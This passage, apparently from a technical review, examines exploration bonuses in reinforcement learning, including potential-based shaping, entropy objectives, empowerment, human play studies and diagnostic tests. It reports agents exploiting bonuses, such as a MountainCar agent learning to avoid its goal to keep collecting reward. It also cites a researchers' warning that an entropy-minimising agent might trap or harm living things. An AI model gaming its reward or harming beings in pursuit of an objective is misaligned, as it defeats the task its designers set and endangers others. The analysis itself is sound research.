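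A bonus works well if it tends to rise with value in the environments the agent will meet. Information gain suits environments where everything the agent can learn is useful, but it can distract the agent where many details are irrelevant. A penalty for surprise can keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but it would also make the taxi avoid Times Square if changing advertisements counted as surprising.

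The theory is limited because it defines value by a task reward and a prior over possible worlds. The people who played Crafter had no score or stated goal, so a researcher would have to assume what they wanted, such as unlocking achievements, before saying which information was valuable to them.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A bonus that helps at first can conflict with the task later, once there is little left to explore. *Potential-based* bonuses avoid this by rewarding changes in a quantity $\phi$, called the potential, rather than its level:

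$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}.$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 10 inside a room and 0 outside it, and $\gamma$ is 1. The agent gets 10 for entering and loses 10 for leaving, so it gains nothing by going in and out. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, each further step inside gives $9 - 10 = -1$, so staying doesn't help either. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such a bonus never changes which policy is best, provided $\phi$ depends only on the state.

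Lidayan, Dennis and Russell extend this to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different states it has visited. Over a lifetime, all the bonus terms cancel except the first, so the total reward is the task return minus $\phi(h_0)$. That constant is the same for every learning algorithm, so the bonus doesn't change which algorithm is best. They also prove that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this in every environment.

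This first theorem is about choosing between learning algorithms. An ordinary agent learns a single policy over many episodes, and the history carries over from one episode to the next. The potential at the end of each episode then remains as a term that the policy can influence. A second theorem therefore requires that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Eventually the potential can hardly rise any further, and from then on a policy that maximises the total reward is almost optimal for the task. All episodes must have the same length, or the agent must receive the remaining terms at once when an episode ends early.

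These conditions are stricter than they look. The researchers name information gain as a natural fit, with the agent's certainty as the potential. The potential would have to be the highest certainty reached so far, because certainty can fall after a surprising outcome, as it did when the door opened in the earlier lever example. A count of different states also fails the conditions in a world that keeps producing new ones, because the count has no upper limit.

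In one experiment, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus for pulling a new lever was always 0.9 higher than for repeating an old one, and once the agent had tried them all, every pull earned the same bonus of −10. Averaged over 32 seeds, the agent tried more levers than one that explored only through random actions, and it still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time.

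When the bonus was 10 times the entropy of the last ten pulls, the agent instead kept switching between the right lever and others. Pulling the right lever every time earns 10 per step and no bonus, whereas cycling through ten levers, including the right one, earns an average of 1 per step from the task and a bonus of about 23. Switching therefore gave the agent more total reward, even though it did worse at the task.

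In a second experiment, one program trained another to be a good learner. The learner had ten pulls to divide between two slot-machine arms. One arm paid out on 10% of pulls and the other on 90%, but the learner didn't know which was which. At first it switched arms too much, so the researchers used a potential equal to the number of times it had pulled the first arm to pay out. This sped up training, and the learner still ended up with the best strategy. When they used the same number directly as a bonus, the learner stuck too much with the first arm that paid, even when it was the 10% arm.

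The third experiment used PPO in MountainCar, with three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

| Bonus | Result over 10 seeds |
|---|---|
| Current distance | Reached further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Change in current distance (a potential over states) | Didn't conflict with the task, but didn't speed up learning |
| Change in the greatest distance so far (a potential over histories) | Explored further sooner and reached the goal sooner |

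The first row shows how longer training can make objective mismatch worse. Early on, a bonus for distance and a reward for escaping both favour climbing the slopes, but a better-trained policy exploits the differences between them. The second row shows that the guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell suggest that the car soon lost the bonus it had gained, because it has to roll back down to build up speed. A bonus based on the greatest distance reached so far avoids this problem, but choosing it required knowing that both slopes matter.

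The researchers also converted ICM's prediction error into this form and tested it in a row of eight states, with a noisy TV near the start and a reward at the far end. With a large enough bonus for prediction error, the agent ended up at the TV. With the converted bonus, it reached the reward sooner than an agent without a bonus. But the researchers had set one part of the potential by hand, at 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so it already rose towards the reward. The other part, based on how accurate the agent's model had become, also helped when used alone, though the accuracy was measured on transitions that the researchers had chosen.

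Potential-based bonuses are of little use to an agent that has no task. Its task return is zero under every learning algorithm, so its lifetime total is $-\phi(h_0)$ whatever it does, and an algorithm that maximised this total exactly would have no reason to explore.

### Maximising or minimising state entropy

Agents such as APT maximise state entropy, but Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Information is Power* for minimising it. They expect an agent to learn more complex behaviour if it has to keep its environment from changing, because it must first find out what is moving and then control it.

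Minimising entropy leads an agent to do nothing if the objective uses the wrong kind of entropy. Suppose a particle wanders evenly over ten cells for 100 steps. The agent can stay in an empty room, follow the particle throughout, or follow it for 20 steps and then stop it permanently.

| Behaviour | Entropy of what the agent sees | Uncertainty about the particle at each step | Entropy of the particle's believed positions over the episode |
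|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Follow | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Follow, then stop it | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

An agent that minimises the entropy of its observations should hide, while one that minimises its uncertainty can keep watching the particle. The agent has a reason to stop the particle only if it minimises the entropy in the last column, which is the one Rhinehart and colleagues want to minimise. It therefore needs a model that keeps track of things it can't currently see, because otherwise it wouldn't know there was anything to control.

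They tested the idea in three environments, using three seeds per method and five million steps. In the first, an agent with a limited view could stop particles that moved around in one of two rooms. In the second, it could turn on the spot and shoot approaching monsters. In the third, it could catch a bouncing box. None of the agents received a task reward.

The results largely match the table. Agents that minimised surprise in their observations tended to hide from moving objects. Agents rewarded for information about the current state found and watched the objects but didn't interfere with them. Agents trained with IC2, the researchers' own method, found and stopped the particles and shot the monsters. An agent rewarded for an estimate of its empowerment didn't gain control, and looked at the moving objects only somewhat more often than a random agent.

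The most direct version of the objective rewards the agent when its current belief is typical of its beliefs so far in the episode. IC2 adds a reward for being uncertain at the moment, and another version adds a reward for information. Agents trained on either of these gained more control than those trained on the direct version. All of these agents also relied on a separate policy that sought information gain to collect data for the model. The experiments therefore support combining information seeking with reducing disorder more than they support minimising entropy alone.

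The results also depend on the choice of environments and scores. Rhinehart and colleagues chose environments with moving things that the agent could affect, and measured control, for example by the share of particles stopped. In a maze where nothing moves, an agent could minimise state entropy by standing still, and would then rank last on map coverage. The experiments show that minimising entropy can produce control, but not that it is a better objective for exploration in general. The researchers also warn that an entropy-minimising agent might trap or harm living things to make them predictable.

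### Empowerment

Some researchers consider empowerment a better account of what drives exploration. Their largest body of evidence comes from people. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to create new ones. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. It gives no external reward, yet some people play for hours.

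The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can lead to. By this measure "human" has a value of 83 and "alien" a value of 1. This is a simpler quantity than the mutual information between actions and outcomes, although it has the same aim of keeping many options open. They compared it with an uncertainty bonus for elements the player has rarely used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}},$$

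where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is how often the player has used element $e$.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment. They were also more likely to continue playing after creating empowering elements, whereas success in itself made them less likely to continue. A mixture of empowerment and uncertainty described their choices best, so the study doesn't show that empowerment replaces the search for information.

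Brändle and colleagues also had simple models play the game. A model that sought empowerment found more elements than people did, while one that sought uncertainty found fewer. But the empowerment model had information about which combinations would work and what they would lead to, while the uncertainty model had only a count of how often it had used each element, so much of the difference may come from this information rather than the objective. To describe people's choices, the researchers used a more realistic version of the empowerment model, in which neural networks estimated the results of combinations from the meanings of words.

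Among artificial agents, the evidence is mixed. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* compared two bonuses in MiniGrid. The empowerment bonus was the difference in loss between two networks that predicted the next observation, one without being given the agent's action and one with it. The other bonus was meant to reflect information gain, but it measured a network's error in reconstructing the current observation from a compressed version, which is closer to novelty. All agents also received a reward for completing the task. The table shows the average number of steps before an agent reliably succeeded, counting runs that never did as ten million steps.

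| Task | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Find a key in a side room and fetch a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

Novelty was significantly better in the first task and empowerment in the third. In the second, none of the differences was significant over all ten runs, although novelty did better when the researchers removed the third run for each agent. They had tuned the settings separately for each task and bonus. The results suggest that a bonus related to empowerment can help exploration, but that the best choice depends on the task.

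One reason is that control and exploration can require opposite things. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell rewrite the mutual information between action and next state as

$$I(S';A\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid s,S').$$

The first term favours trying varied actions. The second penalises situations where the outcome no longer depends on the action, for example because a predator has caught the agent. In Mohamed and Rezende's experiments, agents that sought empowerment avoided predators and blocked the path of flowing lava, even when this meant shutting themselves into a small corner. Confinement like this helps an agent survive but limits how much of its environment it can explore.

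In Crafter, the link between empowerment and achievements may be weak evidence about motives. Tools make more actions possible, so anyone who makes progress gains empowerment, whatever they were trying to do. An agent trained to maximise empowerment in the same game would test this more directly, but Lidayan and colleagues didn't include one.

### Prior knowledge and goals

People might explore well because they know more, not because they pursue a better objective. If the caterpillar's prior probability of finding food on the bush were 2% instead of 10%, the trip would be worth about 400 and the caterpillar would stay on the weed, even with the same objective and ability to plan.

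To test the role of knowledge, Brändle and colleagues ran two experiments with simpler versions of the alchemy game, one of which had no recognisable meanings. Players still favoured empowering elements in the version with meanings, but not in the one without. This is good evidence that people need to know what things are to seek empowerment. Someone who recognises "human" can guess that it will combine with many other things, but couldn't guess this from an unfamiliar symbol. An agent with the same objective but without this knowledge would have to discover the combinations by trial and error.

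Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge this explanation in the 2025 preprint, citing *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) by Rachit Dubey and others. They reply that prior knowledge is useless to a reinforcement-learning system without an objective. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between people and agents comes from prior knowledge and how much from the objective.

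In the journal version, Lidayan and colleagues conclude from adults' higher exploration scores that people have more effective forms of intrinsic motivation than the agents. The comparison can't establish this, because the adults also had a lifetime of knowledge to draw on. NovelD started with no such knowledge and still matched the children on every exploration score except map coverage, though only with a million steps of training. Training experience can evidently make up for some missing knowledge, even with an imperfect bonus. Familiarity with similar games can't fully explain the adults' higher scores, since more of the children than of the adults had played Minecraft.

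Goals are another possible explanation. Some participants talked to themselves while they played, and Lidayan and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify what they said as expressing a goal, a question, both or neither. Among the ten children who spoke enough to be included, those who expressed goals more often also unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The share of questions showed no such relationship, so the result is less likely to reflect only how talkative or engaged a child was.

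The result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and covered ten children, and the researchers call for a larger, preregistered study. Success might also lead children to set goals, since a child who has just made a pickaxe has more to plan for. The 12 adults showed no such correlation. They voiced goals about half as often as the children, in 10% of their remarks compared with 21%, but still explored further. They may have set goals silently or not needed them.

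A goal can also be a way of seeking information. One player suggested finding out what happens when the character dies, and ChatGPT classified this as a goal. The player singled this out as worth knowing, but total information gain gives it no more weight than any equally uncertain fact about the game.

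## Finding the cause in a given agent

Low state entropy in an agent's recorded play can come from the bonus, the learning algorithm or the analyst's measurement. A researcher can tell these causes apart by replacing one component at a time with an exact or simpler version and checking whether the result changes.

The table lists the tests roughly in order of cost. The first four use existing recordings, while the other three need new training runs.

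| Test | Result | Supports | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the objective in the representation the bonus used | High there, low in the analyst's representation | A difference in representation | A learning algorithm that can't earn the bonus |
| | Low in both | A fault in the bonus or the learning algorithm | The analyst's representation as the whole explanation |
| Compare the objective with random and task-reward agents after equal experience | Higher than both | An objective attained at least in part | A complete failure to learn |
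| | Lower than either | A fault in the agent or the representation | An environment that allows no higher value |
| Compute the bonus that the other agents' play would have earned | More than the curious agent earned | The learning algorithm, or too little training | A bonus that is already at its maximum |
| | Less, although their objective is higher | The bonus | Too little bonus as the reason for the gap |
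| Compare the objective with the exploration score | Objective near its maximum, score low | Objective mismatch | The bonus and the learning algorithm |
| | Both low | No particular cause | Objective mismatch as the whole explanation |
| Freeze a source of randomness | Objective rises | Attraction to noise | Causes unrelated to noise as the whole explanation |
| | No change | Another cause | Attraction to that source |
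| Use an exact bonus with the same learning algorithm | Objective rises | The learned bonus | The learning algorithm as the only cause |
| | Stays low | The learning algorithm, or both | The learned bonus as the only cause |
| Plan exactly on the learned bonus | Objective rises | The learning algorithm | The learned bonus as the only cause |
| | Stays low | The learned bonus, or both | The learning algorithm as the only cause |

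### Tests on existing recordings

If the bonus depends on a network's features, the analyst recomputes entropy from those features. The analyst has to run every agent's log through the same frozen copy of the network, because distances computed with differently trained networks aren't comparable.

Computing the bonus that other agents would have earned takes more care, because a bonus depends on what the agent has seen before. Suppose an RND agent has spent all of training wandering, while a task-reward agent has made 100 pickaxes. The RND agent's final predictor was never trained on pickaxes, so it would give a large bonus for all 100. The analyst should instead start with an untrained predictor and train it on the task-reward agent's log from the beginning, so that later pickaxes earn smaller bonuses.

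Suppose the total bonus, computed in this way, is 400 for the curious agent's log and 700 for the task-reward agent's. Then the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that earns more bonus. If the curious agent's total is instead 900 but its log still has lower entropy than the task-reward agent's, the bonus ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

### Tests that need new training runs

A researcher can freeze a noisy television by replacing its pictures with a single still one. If the state includes the pictures, this lowers entropy even if the agent behaves the same way, so the researcher should compare the runs with and without the freeze in a representation that excludes the pictures. In a game that generates a new map for every episode, fixing the map also lets the agent memorise routes. Training a task-reward agent on the fixed map would show how much easier the game has become.

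The next two tests usually require a small world in which the researcher can count every state. The exact bonus for state entropy is $-\ln p(s)$, calculated from a table of visits, while the exact bonus for information gain comes from an exact update of a belief about the dynamics. The exact bonus should have the same average size as the learned one, or the test will also measure the effect of scale. The small world also has to keep the feature that the researcher suspects, so if that is an image encoder, for example, the agent should still see images.

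Bhaskara and Wang changed only the bonus in their grid experiment. They left out ensembles and learned features because these would also have changed the number of models or the representation.

The researcher can plan exactly with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value to the highest available sum of immediate bonus and discounted future value. This takes almost no time on a grid of 100 cells with four actions, which has only 400 state–action pairs. The researcher has to recalculate the plan as the bonus changes, and should measure entropy over the whole run because a single plan may lead to just one room.

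Replacing one component at a time with an exact version can miss the cause when two components are faulty. Suppose an agent reaches an entropy of 1.5 in a grid where the maximum is 4.6. It reaches 1.6 with an exact bonus, 1.7 with exact planning, and 4.2 with both. Each change appears to help little by itself because the other component is still faulty, so the researcher should test all four combinations.

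### Settings that can imitate a deeper fault

An unsuitable setting can produce the same symptoms as a poor bonus or algorithm. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested several settings on eight bonuses, changing one at a time and keeping PPO's own settings fixed. The agents received only the bonus in Super Mario Bros., and both the bonus and a task reward in a MiniGrid maze with a key and a door. Each version had ten seeds and ten million steps. The study measured game scores, so its results show how settings affect performance, not how much entropy or information gain the agents attained.

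**Observation scaling.** RND scored zero in Mario when its inputs were pixel values divided only by 255. It needed inputs scaled by their running mean and standard deviation, as did several other bonuses that use random networks. A quick check is to see whether the fixed network's outputs differ noticeably between observations.

**Bonus normalisation.** Yuan and colleagues write that agents with almost any of the bonuses fail to explore without normalisation. But their list of best settings uses none for RND in either environment, or for ICM and ensemble disagreement in Mario. Because these statements conflict, it is safer to test an agent with and without normalisation. Like VIME's rescaling, normalisation can hide the fact that a bonus has stopped carrying information. Min–max scaling, which did well in Mario, sets the smallest bonus in a batch to 0 and the largest to 1, even if the original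 values were 0.100 and 0.101. The log should therefore include the bonus before normalisation.

**Updates to the bonus network.** The researchers trained the bonus networks on 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the samples and found that no share was best in general. For RIDE, which rewards large changes in a state's features, the best share was 1% in Mario and 100% in the maze. In principle, a network that learns too slowly keeps giving a bonus for familiar states, which looks like attraction to noise. A network that learns too fast may remove the bonus before the policy can respond. Tracking the bonus on a fixed set of familiar and unfamiliar observations would show either problem.

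**Weight against the task reward.** With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 100, while a single task reward of 1 adds at most 1. Multiplying the bonus by 0.01 would balance the two at first, but the bonus would count for too little once it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) describes this problem with fixed weights from 0.001 to 1. Dividing the bonus by its running standard deviation and matching the discounted totals of the two rewards worked best.

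Another option is to estimate the values of the bonus and the task reward separately. In a single hard maze, where PPO never found the goal from the task reward alone, agents with separate estimates did much better than agents that learned from the sum of the two. With 200 different mazes, PPO without a bonus reached the goal about half the time, and the bonuses gave no significant advantage.

In the Atari game Gravitar, PPO scored 1,060 without a bonus and between 130 and 836 when given any one of seven bonuses. In Seaquest, it scored 942 without a bonus, and five of the seven bonuses raised its score, to as much as 8,691. Running an agent with the bonus alone would show whether the task reward is keeping it from maximising entropy or information gain.

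**Random actions.** Under the Crafter study's schedule, about 13% of training actions were random, and nearly all of them came in the first quarter of training. An agent that hasn't found the important states by then depends almost entirely on the bonus to lead it there. A schedule that reduces random actions more slowly would test whether this is the cause.

A schedule chosen for one reward may also work badly for another. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) chose the schedule, learning rate and update frequency for Crafter by testing an agent with the true achievement reward and one without pretraining. They used the same settings for the curious agents after checking that these broadly worked. This may have given the achievement agent an advantage.

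**Memory and initial weights.** Giving the policy a memory noticeably reduced performance with some bonuses. In Mario, the best settings included memory only for E3B and a pseudo-count bonus, which both measure novelty within an episode. Yuan and colleagues recommend orthogonal initial weights, where a network's weight vectors start at right angles to each other, but their best settings for Mario use the ordinary initialisation for six of the eight bonuses.

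A method can look worse than it is if it is trained too briefly or tested on too few seeds. In Mario, ICM completed 2% of the level after one million steps and 30% after ten million, while RIDE went from 50% to 100%. A test that stopped at one million steps would have made ICM look almost useless. If a method works in half of its runs, three seeds will all fail 12.5% of the time, but 13 seeds will almost never all fail.

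Yuan and colleagues also compared their implementations with earlier published results. The table shows average returns in two sizes of the key-and-door maze, the larger after ten million steps and the smaller after one million. RE3 is a nearest-neighbour entropy bonus like APT's, but with a fixed random encoder.

| Bonus | Larger maze, earlier | Larger maze, RLeXplore | Smaller maze, earlier | Smaller maze, RLeXplore |
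|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| ICM | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| RND | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| RIDE | 0.25 | 0.12 | – | – |
| RE3 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The researchers attribute the improvements largely to careful tuning of details. But the agent without a bonus improved too, and the earlier agents had learned with algorithms other than PPO. Some of RND's rise from 0 to 0.60 therefore probably comes from PPO rather than a better version of the bonus. RIDE did worse than PPO without any bonus. The RLeXplore figures are averages over only three seeds, so small differences mean little.

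### APT in Crafter

In the Crafter study, the task-reward agent attained more entropy than APT with the same inputs, algorithm (Rainbow DQN) and number of steps (one million). A million steps are therefore enough to attain higher entropy, and Rainbow DQN can learn the necessary behaviour, at least from a fixed reward. NovelD also attained more entropy than APT, although its bonus changes during training. This makes it less likely that Rainbow DQN fails with changing bonuses in general, but it could still fail with APT's bonus.

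The cause could still be the representation, the estimator, the length of training or the learning algorithm. The 2025 preprint by Lidayan and colleagues doesn't give APT's encoder, number of neighbours or bonus scaling, and reports no run that distinguishes between these four causes.

**Representation.** *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduced APT with an encoder that learned from images. The encoder learned to give similar features to copies of the same image with small shifts and changes of colour, and different features to other images. The Crafter agents received labels for the cells in view. Labels have no colours to change, so the Crafter encoder must have differed from the original.

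The encoder had a large effect in Atari. After pretraining and a short period of training on the task reward, the median score was 47.50 with the learned encoder and 33.24 with a fixed random one, where 100 is human level. The same learning algorithm without pretraining scored 26.8, so even random features were useful. In Crafter, the encoder may have mainly captured the landscape, and the study's measure leaves out most of the landscape.

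**Estimator.** Published formulas for APT's bonus differ more than they seem to. Liu and Abbeel raise each distance to the power of the number of features and add 1 before taking the logarithm. Their text gives 15 features, but their table of settings gives 5. Du and colleagues describe the bonus as the logarithm of the distance, without the power or the added 1. The table shows the bonus each version would give if all the neighbours were at the same distance.

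| Version of the bonus | Distance 0.5 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + distance) | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| ln(1 + distance to the power 5) | 0.03 | 3.50 |
| ln(1 + distance to the power 15) | 0.00003 | 10.40 |
| ln(distance) | −0.69 | 0.69 |

With the power of 15, an agent gets almost no bonus until it reaches a state very unlike the others. With the plain logarithm, distances below 1 give a negative bonus. If most distances were that small, an agent in Crafter could increase its total by dying early, which would leave it little time to build anything. The average bonus and episode length would show whether this happens.

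APT's bonus also depends on the batch in which it looks for neighbours. Du and colleagues used batches of 64 in Crafter. A state that makes up 1% of stored experience would be missing from 53% of such batches, and would then look new. It would be missing from less than 1% of batches of 512, the size Liu and Abbeel used for simulated robots. Rainbow DQN normally replays transitions with large errors more often. If APT took its neighbours from batches sampled this way, its bonus would measure rarity among the replayed transitions instead of in the agent's experience.

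**Length of training.** APT may learn more slowly than the other agents in Crafter, where it trained for one million steps. Liu and Abbeel pretrained it for 250 million steps in Atari and five million with simulated robots. After five million steps in Ms. Pac-Man, APT had reached nearly 27 times as many distinct memory states of the game as an agent rewarded only for staying alive.

**Learning algorithm.** The original APT agent for Atari also learned action values, using several techniques from Rainbow DQN. Value learning can therefore work with this bonus, at least with much more training. Liu and Abbeel still name the changing bonus as a limitation, and expect better optimisation methods to improve results. Their agent recalculates the bonus whenever it samples old experience. If the Crafter version stored the bonus instead, it would have learned from outdated bonuses.

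APT also did poorly when Du and colleagues tested it in Crafter. They had expanded the game from 17 actions to 260, including useless ones such as drinking a furnace. APT unlocked fewer than three achievements per episode, compared with nine for an agent rewarded for the achievements themselves. RND also unlocked fewer than three, as did an agent that earned an exactly computed reward for each new combination of action and object in an episode. That last agent had no encoder or entropy estimator, so faults in those components can't explain its result. Objective mismatch is a more likely explanation, because most of the combinations were useless. But the researchers didn't measure entropy, so their experiment doesn't explain why APT attained so little of it in the other study.

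The recorded episodes would allow a first test without any new training. If APT's entropy is higher than the other agents' when calculated over views of the landscape, APT found variety that the study's measure leaves out. Four training runs could then separate the remaining causes. Each run needs about 13 seeds, as in the original study.

| Run | What higher entropy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Exact count-based bonus on the states used in the study's measure | The cause is the representation or the estimator |
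| APT's nearest-neighbour bonus, with features taken directly from those states | The cause is the representation |
| Original APT for ten million steps | The cause is too little training |
| Original APT bonus with PPO for ten million steps, compared with the previous run | The cause is Rainbow DQN |

The exact bonus is the best place to start. If it raises entropy, Rainbow DQN and a million steps are enough, and the nearest-neighbour run can show whether the representation or the estimator is at fault. If only the exact bonus raises entropy, the estimator is the likely cause. If neither does, the longer runs matter more. Comparing with PPO takes ten million steps because PPO doesn't reuse old experience and usually learns more slowly per step.

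Given the results for NovelD and the task-reward agent, the representation and the estimator seem the likelier causes. This is an inference from agents with different rewards, and there could also be two faults at once. Success with the exact bonus would not be enough to show that the agent explored better, because its reward would count the same states as the measure. The exploration scores would have to rise too.
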